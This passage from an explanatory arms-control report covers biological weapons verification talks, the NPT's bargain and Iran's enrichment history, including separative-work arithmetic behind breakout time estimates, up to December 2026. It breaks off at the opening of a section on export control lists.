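On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said redrafting could not fix it. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because thousands of legitimate sites could do banned work and a government that wanted weapons could use a site it had not declared. Inspectors would then report that everything they had seen was in order, which would create false confidence. Mahley also argued that visits would put at risk the commercial secrets of drug and biotechnology companies and the details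 of American defences against germ weapons.

Supporters of the protocol answered that it was meant to make cheating harder, not to find every hidden programme. A government that cheated would have to keep a false story consistent through years of declarations and visits. Supporters also found it odd that Washington complained the visits were weak, since American negotiators had spent years pressing for weaker ones. On trade secrets, they noted that the chemical industry was already inspected under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that the draft let a host limit what visitors could see. Britain had run trial inspections at its own sites in the 1990s and concluded that companies could protect their secrets.

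The United States had the stronger argument on detection. UNSCOM had far stronger powers than the protocol offered, and it still needed four years to establish the truth about one plant. But Mahley was comparing the protocol with reliable detection, when the alternative was a treaty with no inspectors. The supporters had the stronger case on secrecy, although a biotechnology company's most valuable secret may be a living organism, and anyone who leaves with a sample can grow more. A small sample poses less risk to a chemical plant. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have since built a general theory of arms control around this tension between detecting violations and exposing secrets.

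The protocol might not have passed even without the American objection. China, Iran and several other countries wanted it to loosen Western controls on biological exports, which Western governments refused to do. But the American rejection ended the negotiations. In December 2001 the United States also proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the members' review conference broke up in disarray and adjourned for a year. The group has not met since, although nobody has formally abolished it.

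### Where verification stands in late 2026

The members took up verification again at their review conference in December 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over that conference, told the group in August 2026 that the decision had broken a "21-year-old deadlock", according to a UN transcript. Members returned to the subject partly because Russia claimed in 2022 that the United States and Ukraine were involved in biological weapons activity, according to Arms Control Today (2024). Washington and Kyiv denied it, and the convention had no inspectors to check.

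The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends that another group spend several years developing verification measures, so none are imminent. The new group would consider mandatory declarations, on-site checks and ways to investigate accusations quickly, while protecting national security information and trade secrets. The draft also encourages governments to try out inspection methods with companies, as Britain did in the 1990s. The new group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032.

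In February 2026, members disagreed over whether every verification measure had to be legally binding or whether some could be voluntary, the arms control writer Richard Guthrie reported in CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). He also recorded complaints that the consensus rule gives each state a veto.

By the end of August negotiators had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They had also settled most of the passage on what the verification talks would cover. However, every agreed passage lapses if the members cannot agree on the whole report. The United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" during the August session, and Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The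 BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported in September that export controls were also still in dispute. The same issue had divided the negotiators on the protocol a quarter of a century earlier.

The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in a video message on the opening day, urged members to agree on the report that week so that the 2027 review conference could act on it. Members were still discussing the passage on verification. If they agree, a new round of talks about inspections will follow, more than 50 years after the convention took effect.

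## How the nuclear treaty trades peaceful use for a promise not to build weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, opened for signature in 1968, four years before the Biological Weapons Convention. Unlike the biological treaty, it gave international inspectors a role from the start. It also required more of most members, because they had to forgo nuclear weapons while five countries kept theirs. In return, the treaty offered them civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate about disarmament.

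### What each side promised

Under the treaty, countries that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Non-nuclear-weapon states promise in Article II not to manufacture or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" (full text in the UN disarmament office's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The biological and chemical treaties make legality depend on purpose, but Article II bans every nuclear explosive, even one meant for digging a canal. The treaty does not define "manufacture", so a government can learn a good deal about bombs before it clearly violates the article.

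Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Safeguards apply to all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful programme, including material it produced itself. Members may not export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards cover the material. Because the system tracks uranium and plutonium, it is much better at detecting missing plutonium than at detecting bomb design work done on paper.

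The main reward is in Article IV, which recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy peacefully and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Under the article, countries able to help others develop nuclear energy should do so, with particular regard to poorer regions.

Article VI obliges all members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline. It is hard to prove that the United States or Russia has negotiated in bad faith, whereas inspectors can check whether a country such as Belgium has diverted plutonium. *Is the NPT too big to fail?* (Gaillot, 2026) describes the whole exchange as a "grand bargain" and notes that members later tried to make the disarmament part more specific, with 13 practical steps in 2000 and a 64-point action plan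 in 2010.

Under Article X, a member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. It must explain those events to the other members and the UN Security Council, but it does not need their approval. The treaty required its members to decide after 25 years how long it would remain in force, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

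### Whether Article IV includes a right to enrich

The NPT bans the weapon but permits the two processes that produce its essential ingredient. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Power companies use both to make fuel, but a government with either kind of plant can also make material for a bomb. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, by the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2017), quotes a history of the bomb that calls Article IV a "giant loophole" for this reason.

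Iran and many developing countries hold that the right to peaceful nuclear energy includes the right to make the fuel. Iran was still pressing its case in October 2026, when its envoy told the UN General Assembly that the IAEA and the Security Council were guilty of hypocrisy, according to Press TV's *No state can rewrite NPT to undermine Tehran’s right to nuclear energy* (2026). The United States says the treaty grants no such right. Wendy Sherman, then the chief American negotiator with Iran, told a Senate committee in 2013 that Article IV does not mention enrichment.

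Sherman was correct about the wording, but Article III makes it hard to argue that the treaty forbids enrichment. It sets conditions for supplying non-nuclear-weapon states with equipment "for the processing, use or production of special fissionable material", which includes plutonium and enriched uranium. The drafters would not have needed those conditions if the treaty allowed only nuclear-weapon states to use such equipment. But the right in Article IV applies only to peaceful purposes and "in conformity with" the ban on making weapons, so a state that enriches uranium for a bomb cannot rely on it. Article IV also does not oblige any particular supplier to sell an enrichment plant to any particular customer.

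The United States has tried to negotiate promises from other countries to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, which it could not get through the treaty. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, discusses the "Gold Standard", a type of cooperation agreement that includes this promise. The United Arab Emirates accepted one in 2009, but few countries want to give up an option that their neighbours keep. Cleary judges that American governments have not been consistent in this effort.

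### Latency, hedging and weapons programmes

Nuclear latency is a state's capacity, gained from civilian nuclear technology, to build nuclear weapons. A state can have it without wanting a bomb, because engineers who enrich uranium for power stations have most of the skills needed to enrich it for weapons.

A weapons programme involves a decision as well as a capacity. Miller counts a state as pursuing nuclear weapons once it takes an important step towards them, such as making a cabinet-level decision or developing technology that has no other use. A hedging government has taken no such step, but it deliberately maintains high latency, meaning the capacity to build a bomb later.

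Japan has a great deal of nuclear latency, or capacity to build weapons. It has an advanced nuclear industry, its own enrichment technology and more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. It has no known weapons programme, and IAEA inspectors watch its plants closely. It is harder to say whether Japan keeps this capacity as a hedge. A 1969 policy paper from its foreign ministry recommended that Japan stay without nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the technical and economic ability to make them. But Japan also had a civilian reason to want plutonium, because it imported nearly all its energy and planned to reuse the plutonium as fuel.

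Japan's nuclear industry may even make a Japanese bomb less likely. Miller describes the industry as a powerful opponent of any weapons programme, because foreign suppliers would probably stop selling it uranium if Japan started one. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, Japanese industry officials opposed even discussing nuclear weapons because they feared it would harm their reprocessing plans. Miller acknowledges that the industry's influence is hard to separate from the effects of American protection and public hostility to nuclear weapons.

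The NPT does not prohibit having the ability to build nuclear weapons (latency) or deliberately keeping that option open (hedging). Inspectors can weigh Japan's plutonium but cannot check how seriously its leaders still take the 1969 advice. The treaty therefore depends on other countries having enough time to respond between a government's decision to build a bomb and the bomb's completion.

### Peaceful nuclear explosions

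In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and to release natural gas from rock. Article V promised non-nuclear-weapon states a share of the benefits. They would pay as little as possible for the explosive devices, and nothing for the research behind them. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to give them the devices or control over them, so in effect a nuclear-weapon state would have to bring the explosive and set it off on the customer's behalf.

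India had refused to join the treaty. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes, and it maintained that it had kept the promise. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the project, admitted that the device was a bomb.

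India's leaders may have been sincere when they called their 1974 nuclear test peaceful, but their intentions made little practical difference. An explosive that can dig a harbour can also be used as a weapon, and Indian scientists learned the same things about their design from the test whatever the government called it. An inspector can compare the amount of botulinum toxin in a clinic with what its patients need, but quantity offers no similar check on nuclear explosives, because a single one can destroy a city.

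The permission lapsed in practice over the next two decades, though Article V remains in the NPT. The United States gave up on peaceful explosions in the 1970s, partly because nobody wanted to buy the radioactive natural gas they released. The Soviet Union carried out more than 100 of them before stopping in 1988. During negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, China asked for an exception for peaceful explosions but dropped the demand in 1996. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and its members could later allow peaceful ones only by consensus. It has never entered into force, but in 2000 the NPT's members agreed to interpret Article V in light of it.

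Governments gave up this exception fairly easily because peaceful explosions had proved to have little use and no large industry depended on them. Closing the exception for enrichment would be much harder because many countries' power stations run on enriched uranium.

### Whether civilian programmes lead to weapons

Political scientists disagree about how much civilian nuclear technology contributes to the spread of weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received this help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann also studied the cases of India and Pakistan, and concluded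 that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

One difficulty is that a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to sign cooperation agreements, so the desire for a bomb may lead to some agreements rather than result from them. Another is that an agreement may not be carried out. Miller points out that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor.

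Miller therefore looked at power reactors instead of agreements, and left out research reactors. He recorded whether each country had a power reactor in each year from 1954 to 2000 and whether it began pursuing nuclear weapons the following year, which gave him 6,198 observations. He also compared how weapons programmes fared with and without an accompanying energy programme.

| Miller's comparison | Without an energy programme | With an energy programme |
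|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only operating reactors | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| The same, also counting reactors under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 15.2% | 48.1% |
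| Years of pursuing weapons in which the country faced US sanctions | 8.9% | 29% |

The second row's apparent support for Fuhrmann rests on only four weapons programmes in 780 observations (0.51 per cent). One of the four is Iran's, which began while work on the country's reactor was suspended. Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, and so better able to build bombs anyway. After Miller allowed for wealth and industrial capacity, the odds of starting a weapons programme were about 40 per cent higher in countries with energy programmes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. None of Miller's nine main statistical models showed a clear effect of energy programmes in either direction.

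Miller concedes that these tests could easily miss a moderate effect because there are so few weapons programmes to study. They are better evidence against a large effect, and his simpler counts also suggest there isn't one. Twenty-eight countries with energy programmes never pursued nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. Only Argentina had a working power reactor before it started a weapons programme, and scholars still argue over whether it wanted a bomb.

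Miller's explanation is that an energy programme attracts attention and makes a country dependent on foreign suppliers. American intelligence was less likely to underestimate a weapons programme if the country had power reactors, although it overestimated such programmes far more often. This finding comes from 60 declassified assessments, which may not be typical. A country that imports its fuel also has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

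Sweden designed its early nuclear energy programme to help it make plutonium for weapons. By 1963 its officials had concluded that reactors running on American enriched uranium made more financial sense, but buying the fuel meant accepting American safeguards. Sweden dropped its weapons plans later in the decade, for this and other reasons. Taiwan did start a weapons programme. When its officials discussed American demands in 1977, most said Taiwan had to accept them, because it would soon get half its electricity from nuclear plants and the United States controlled the fuel.

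A government that wants to hide a weapons programme may find that easier without nuclear power stations. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq obtained enrichment technology largely in secret. In 1983 the CIA reported that it could not identify an Iraqi weapons programme and that Iraq would need a foreign reactor to make much progress. By the time of the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was probably only a few years from building a crude bomb.

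Fuhrmann and Miller disagree in large part because they measure different things. India made its 1974 device with plutonium from a research reactor, which supports Fuhrmann's warning about innocuous help but would not appear in Miller's count of power reactors. Miller also accepts that India, Pakistan and South Africa used energy programmes to justify the plants that made their bomb material. The two studies together suggest that power stations running on imported fuel are fairly safe to permit, while training, research reactors and especially fuel-making plants carry more risk. The safety of power stations also depends on safeguards and sanctions, since Miller attributes the weak link between energy and weapons largely to governments that expected a strong link and set up these controls to prevent it.

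### Nine nuclear-armed states

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so North Korea is the only country to have joined it and then acquired nuclear weapons.

NTI credits the NPT and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. The Federation of American Scientists credits concerted action by the United States. The two explanations overlap, since the treaty set a rule that American pressure helped enforce. Neither should get credit for the whole difference between the forecast and the outcome, because Kennedy was warning about what might happen, and some of the countries that worried people in 1963 might have stopped anyway.

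Civilian nuclear power has meanwhile continued in dozens of countries. By that measure, the NPT has permitted benign uses while keeping nuclear weapons rare despite strong demand, which few other bans have done.

### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not formally tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. It had kept their construction secret for years, and later satellite images showed that no power lines connected them to the grid. Miller reports that American intelligence had spotted the first reactor in 1982, two years into construction, and took another two years to realise that it was well suited to making plutonium. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs by the time inspectors arrived.

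When the IAEA asked for access to more sites, North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it was leaving the treaty. It suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal took effect. The next year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for two power reactors of a type less suited to weapons. That deal collapsed after the United States accused it in 2002 of enriching uranium in secret. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that only one day of the old notice period remained. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

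The NPT's members have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid, and the Security Council did not penalise the country for leaving. Article X does not require a departing state to return or dismantle what it acquired as a member. The standard safeguards agreement lasts only as long as membership does, so a country can build up its nuclear industry under inspection, leave, and lawfully end the inspections. Only North Korea has tried this. But the right to withdraw weakens the treaty's central exchange, because a state can end its promise not to build weapons in three months and keep the technology it received in return, which lasts for decades.

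### The 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's members hold a conference about every five years to review how it is working. The latest, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), a main obstacle was a sentence in the final draft stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping a criticism of Iran. Iran refused to accept it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA safeguards.

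The conference president, Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, saw that he had no consensus and never put the draft forward for a decision. He then asked members to agree at least on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

Wan (2026) argues in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* that the dispute over Iran drew attention away from a draft that was already weak. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The draft called only for "constructive dialogue", although New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, had expired. The draft also lost a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected.

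The failure changed nobody's legal obligations, and most members said they still supported the treaty. The attacks on Iran may do more lasting damage, because they weaken the assumption that a country gains some security by opening its nuclear sites to inspectors. Supporters of the attacks would answer that Iran had already broken its side of the bargain, since the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. The next review conference is due in 2031.

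## Uranium enrichment limits and the time needed to make bomb material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not specify how far members may enrich uranium or how much they may keep, even if Article IV allows them to make their own fuel, as Iran argues. Governments worried about one country's programme therefore had to negotiate limits themselves. The most detailed were in the 2015 agreement with Iran, which restricted the country's programme for fixed periods without closing it.

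### What the percentages mean

About 0.7 per cent of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb, and nearly all the rest are the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most modern enrichment plants separate the two by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which exploit the small difference in weight. A single centrifuge separates very little, as the Belfer Center's *The Iran War* explains, so a plant has to pass the gas through many of them in turn.

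Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapon-grade uranium is enriched to around 90 per cent. The IAEA's 20 per cent boundary for highly enriched uranium is a convention, since the material's properties do not change abruptly at that level. Some legitimate uses reach the boundary, such as Iran's research reactor in Tehran, which runs on 20 per cent fuel and helps to produce medical isotopes.

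A percentage makes a good legal limit because inspectors can measure it from a sample or with an instrument attached to a plant's pipes. But the scale is misleading, because uranium enriched to 20 per cent has already had most of the work needed to reach 90 per cent.

### Separative work

Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent uranium-235, a plant has to remove roughly 825 of the other atoms, leaving 175. Reaching 20 per cent means removing another 140. Going from 20 to 60 per cent removes about 23 more, and going from 60 to 90 per cent removes only four.

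Counting atoms gives the right idea but not the real cost. Engineers measure the effort in separative work, which MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) defines as follows:

S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

F, P and W are the masses of the uranium fed into the plant, the enriched product and the waste, and f, p and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture gets purer in either one, so S measures how much more separated the uranium is when it leaves the plant than when it arrived. The energy and equipment a plant needs are proportional to S, which is measured in kilograms of separative work, usually called separative work units.

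Suppose a plant starts with natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and makes 1 kilogram of uranium at 90 per cent, leaving waste at 0.3 per cent. That kilogram contains 900 grams of uranium-235. The fair comparison is with the amount of less-enriched uranium that contains the same 900 grams, assuming that no uranium-235 is lost between enrichment levels.

| Enrichment | Uranium holding 900 g of uranium-235 | Separative work already done | Share of the total |
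|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 22.5 kg | 119 units | 62% |
| 20% | 4.5 kg | 172 units | 89% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 units | 97.5% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 units | 100% |

In enriching uranium for a bomb, the first 3.3 percentage points take 62 per cent of the work, while the last 30 take 2.5 per cent. A state can therefore legally do more than half the work by enriching only to reactor fuel, and at 20 per cent it has nearly finished.

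The formula gives 125.4 units of work per kilogram of 60 per cent uranium, or about 55,290 units for the 440.9 kilograms Iran held. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, calculated about 55,330 units for the same stock, a difference of less than 0.1 per cent. The group calculated that enriching the stock to 90 per cent would take another 564 units, about 1 per cent of the work already done. The table's figure is higher because it is based on the plant recovering nearly all the uranium-235, while a government in a hurry could leave some of it in the waste.

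### What breakout time leaves out

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. It excludes the work of turning that uranium into a weapon. *Appendix D*, the Arms Control Association's explanation of breakout calculations written for the 2015 agreement, estimates that this work would take several months or longer. A government could also hide it more easily than enrichment at a plant that inspectors visit.

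The time needed to make bomb material is calculated by dividing the separative work still required by the amount a country's centrifuges can do in a month. A larger or more highly enriched uranium stock reduces the work required, and more or better centrifuges increase the monthly capacity.

Both numbers describe known plants, and the result assumes that a government would rush for a single bomb. The Arms Control Association thought that highly improbable, because Iran would be risking everything on one untested device. American intelligence agencies judged that if Iran decided to build weapons, it would more likely use secret plants, which analysts call a sneak-out. Breakout time is best read as a measure of how much warning other governments would have if a country used its known plants.

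### How the 2015 agreement bought a year

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), which Iran reached with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States, aimed to extend Iran's breakout time, the time needed to make bomb material, to at least a year for at least a decade. It had been two to three months. Extending it required several limits in combination. In return, the other governments would lift sanctions.

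| Limit | Duration | Effect on a breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment no higher than 3.67% | 15 years | Less work already done on each kilogram |
| Stock of no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas | 15 years | Fewer kilograms to start from |
| Enrichment capacity of 5,060 first-generation centrifuges | 10 years | Slower work |
| No enrichment at Fordow, an underground site | 15 years | No enrichment in the plant hardest to attack |
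| IAEA surveillance of key centrifuge parts | 20 years | Harder to equip a secret plant |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | Harder to supply a secret plant |

Rough arithmetic shows why none of these limits would have been enough alone. The IAEA's yardstick for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Uranium makes up about two-thirds of the weight of the gas, so 300 kilograms of gas at 3.67 per cent holds about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of the yardstick. Enriching uranium to that level takes 59 per cent of the work needed to reach bomb grade. With a full legal stockpile, Iran would therefore have done about 18 per cent of the work needed to make enough material for one bomb.

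If the limits together kept Iran a year away from having enough bomb material, removing any one of them would have shortened that time. With no limit on the stock, Iran could have saved up about a tonne of the same gas, which holds all 25 kilograms. Only 41 per cent of the work would have remained, and it would have taken about six months. With no cap on the percentage, 300 kilograms of gas at 20 per cent would have left less than two months' work. With no limit on centrifuges, Iran could have run three times as many, about as many as it had installed before the agreement, and finished in roughly four months. These figures ignore start-up delays and changes in how much uranium-235 a plant leaves in the waste, but they show how each limit depended on the others.

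The agreement limited the type of centrifuge as well as the number, because newer models enrich uranium several times faster. Iran agreed to replace failed centrifuges only with the same model, and to test advanced models in ways that did not build up enriched uranium. The civilian use for 20 per cent uranium was fuel for the Tehran reactor, so Iran would turn its remaining stock into that fuel and could buy more at market prices.

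Inspections aren't part of the calculation of how long Iran would need to make bomb material, but a year of warning is useless if nobody notices that Iran has started. Iran accepted instruments that measured enrichment continuously, electronic seals, and a procedure for settling disputes over access. Long-term monitoring of ore and centrifuge parts addressed the risk of a "sneak-out", in which Iran would make the material at a secret plant, because such a plant would need both.

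### From compliance to 60 per cent

Iran had to act before it got sanctions relief. By 16 January 2016 the IAEA had certified that Iran had eliminated 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and stopped enriching at Fordow, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran had also removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, about two-thirds of its total.

In May 2018 President Donald Trump announced that the United States was leaving the agreement, and American sanctions returned. Fourteen months later, in July 2019, the IAEA first verified that Iran had exceeded the limits, according to a briefing hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Iran then dropped the limits in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and the IAEA could no longer monitor the workshops that make centrifuges. That April Iran began enriching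 uranium to 60 per cent.

In January 2023 inspectors found uranium particles enriched to 83.7 per cent at Fordow, according to the *Escalation Timeline* by FDD, a think tank that opposed the agreement. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations. By November 2024, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024), Iran could have made its first 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in a week or less. Iran might have finished before inspectors arrived.

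A week was an estimate of how quickly Iran could produce enough material for a bomb. It did not show that Iran had decided to restart its organised weapons programme, which American intelligence agencies had long held was halted in 2003. But the agreement's main benefit had been time to respond to such a decision, and almost none of that time was left.

### The strikes and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iran. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, striking three nuclear sites.

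Murphy (2026) reported in the Reuters dispatch *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. Iranian officials have said the country stopped enriching because of the damage, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. No inspector has been able to confirm this claim.

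The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) gives the agency's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium when the bombing started as 9,874.9 kilograms. That was nearly 50 times the 2015 limit, counting only the uranium in the gas for both figures. Most of it was enriched to 5 per cent or less. The 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent made up less than 5 per cent of the total by weight, but about half of the separative work. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported that this material, if enriched further, would be enough for 10 weapons by the IAEA's yardstick.

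Before the war, the IAEA had verified all but 8 of those 440.9 kilograms. It now cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025, agreed to new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, and cancelled them in November after the IAEA's board passed a resolution against Iran. On 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect talks in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had attended the talks to advise on verification.

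In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA told its members that it did not know the exact location of Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether the plant held nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network there. The agency also reported regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran is thought to keep its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The Arms Control Association infers in *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) that the agency fears Iran is moving some of that stock towards the new plant.

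Nobody can calculate a useful breakout time under these conditions, because both the amount of enrichment work remaining and Iran's capacity to do it are unknown. Iran may have no working enrichment plant, but uranium at 60 per cent needs so little further enrichment that even a small one would matter.

### Where the talks stand in December 2026

There is no agreement on either capping Iran's enrichment or ending it completely, though UN Security Council resolutions from 2006 to 2010 formally require Iran to suspend all enrichment. The 2015 agreement lifted these resolutions, but they took effect again in September 2025 after Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking its commitments. The IAEA treats them as binding, but Iran, Russia and China reject their return.

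A ceasefire began on 8 April 2026, and on 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). American officials said the draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported. Dilution undoes the separative work, which Iran would have to repeat to return the uranium to its earlier enrichment level. The two sides missed their 17 August deadline for settling the nuclear questions.

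The subjects under negotiation closely resemble those of 2015. Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) listed enrichment limits, the uranium stockpile, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections. Washington had earlier demanded zero enrichment, but in October Vice President JD Vance called for "meaningful" cuts. Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether he was retreating from that demand or describing first steps. In November Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), citing an Al Arabiya report based on unnamed sources, described a Qatari and Pakistani proposal to restore the 3.67 per cent cap, but no deal followed.

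Two days later Trump said the United States did not need a deal and moved Vance to domestic issues. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran's security chief also ruled out sending the enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. At the IAEA board meeting on 19 November, Grossi reported that the quarter's only inspections had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in an interview quoted on 6 December that diplomacy was still possible, but only if Washington first met Iran's seven demands or took steps to build trust.

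### Two readings of the 2015 limits

Supporters of the agreement argue that its enrichment limits worked until the United States withdrew. Iran gave up most of its uranium and centrifuges, and the IAEA verified no breach of the limits until more than a year after the withdrawal. The way the limits were defined also worked, since nobody found a way to make bomb material while staying under 3.67 per cent, and when Iran exceeded the limits, inspectors could measure by how much.

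Critics see any permitted enrichment as a continuing risk. The agreement left Iran with working centrifuges, trained staff and a research programme, and Iran went from first breaching the limits to enriching uranium to 60 per cent in under two years. Even without a breach, the ten-year limit on centrifuges would have ended around the beginning of 2026, and the percentage and stockpile limits about five years later. The text also provided for Iran's enrichment to grow into a commercial programme. Before Trump left the deal, members of Congress had introduced bills to fix what they saw as its weaknesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2018). IEER (2005), an American energy research institute, had raised a broader concern before the deal, warning that a larger civilian trade in enrichment equipment would make illicit sales harder to spot.

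The critics are right about the time limits. Three and a half years of compliance also can't show what Iran would have done in 2031, with a larger industry and no cap. But their argument for demanding zero enrichment is weaker. The Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching from 2006, and Iran continued, building up to roughly 19,000 centrifuges before it accepted limits. Natanz, its main enrichment site, had begun as a secret plant. The negotiators in 2015 were therefore choosing between enrichment that inspectors could measure and enrichment that Iran would continue without an agreed limit.

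Bombing has come closer to stopping enrichment than the resolutions did, if Iranian officials are telling the truth about the damage. It also left the IAEA unable to track the uranium that Iran had already enriched. A government that wants to restore a 3.67 per cent cap, or ban enrichment entirely, now first has to find 440.9 kilograms of uranium that inspectors were previously able to weigh.

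## Export control lists and performance limits

The 2015 limits on Iran applied to an existing nuclear programme. Governments also control what their own companies sell abroad, to try to stop dangerous programmes from starting. They usually do this with a list of goods and a set of performance limits, and have used this method for missiles, encryption software and AI chips.

### How a control list works

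An entry on a control list names an item and often sets a threshold for some measure of performance, such as range or speed. The 35-country Missile Technology Control Regime uses the *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) as its control list. The first entry covers complete rockets that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. A company needs a licence to export one, and officials grant or refuse licences case by case, as they do under the EU's dual-use rules.

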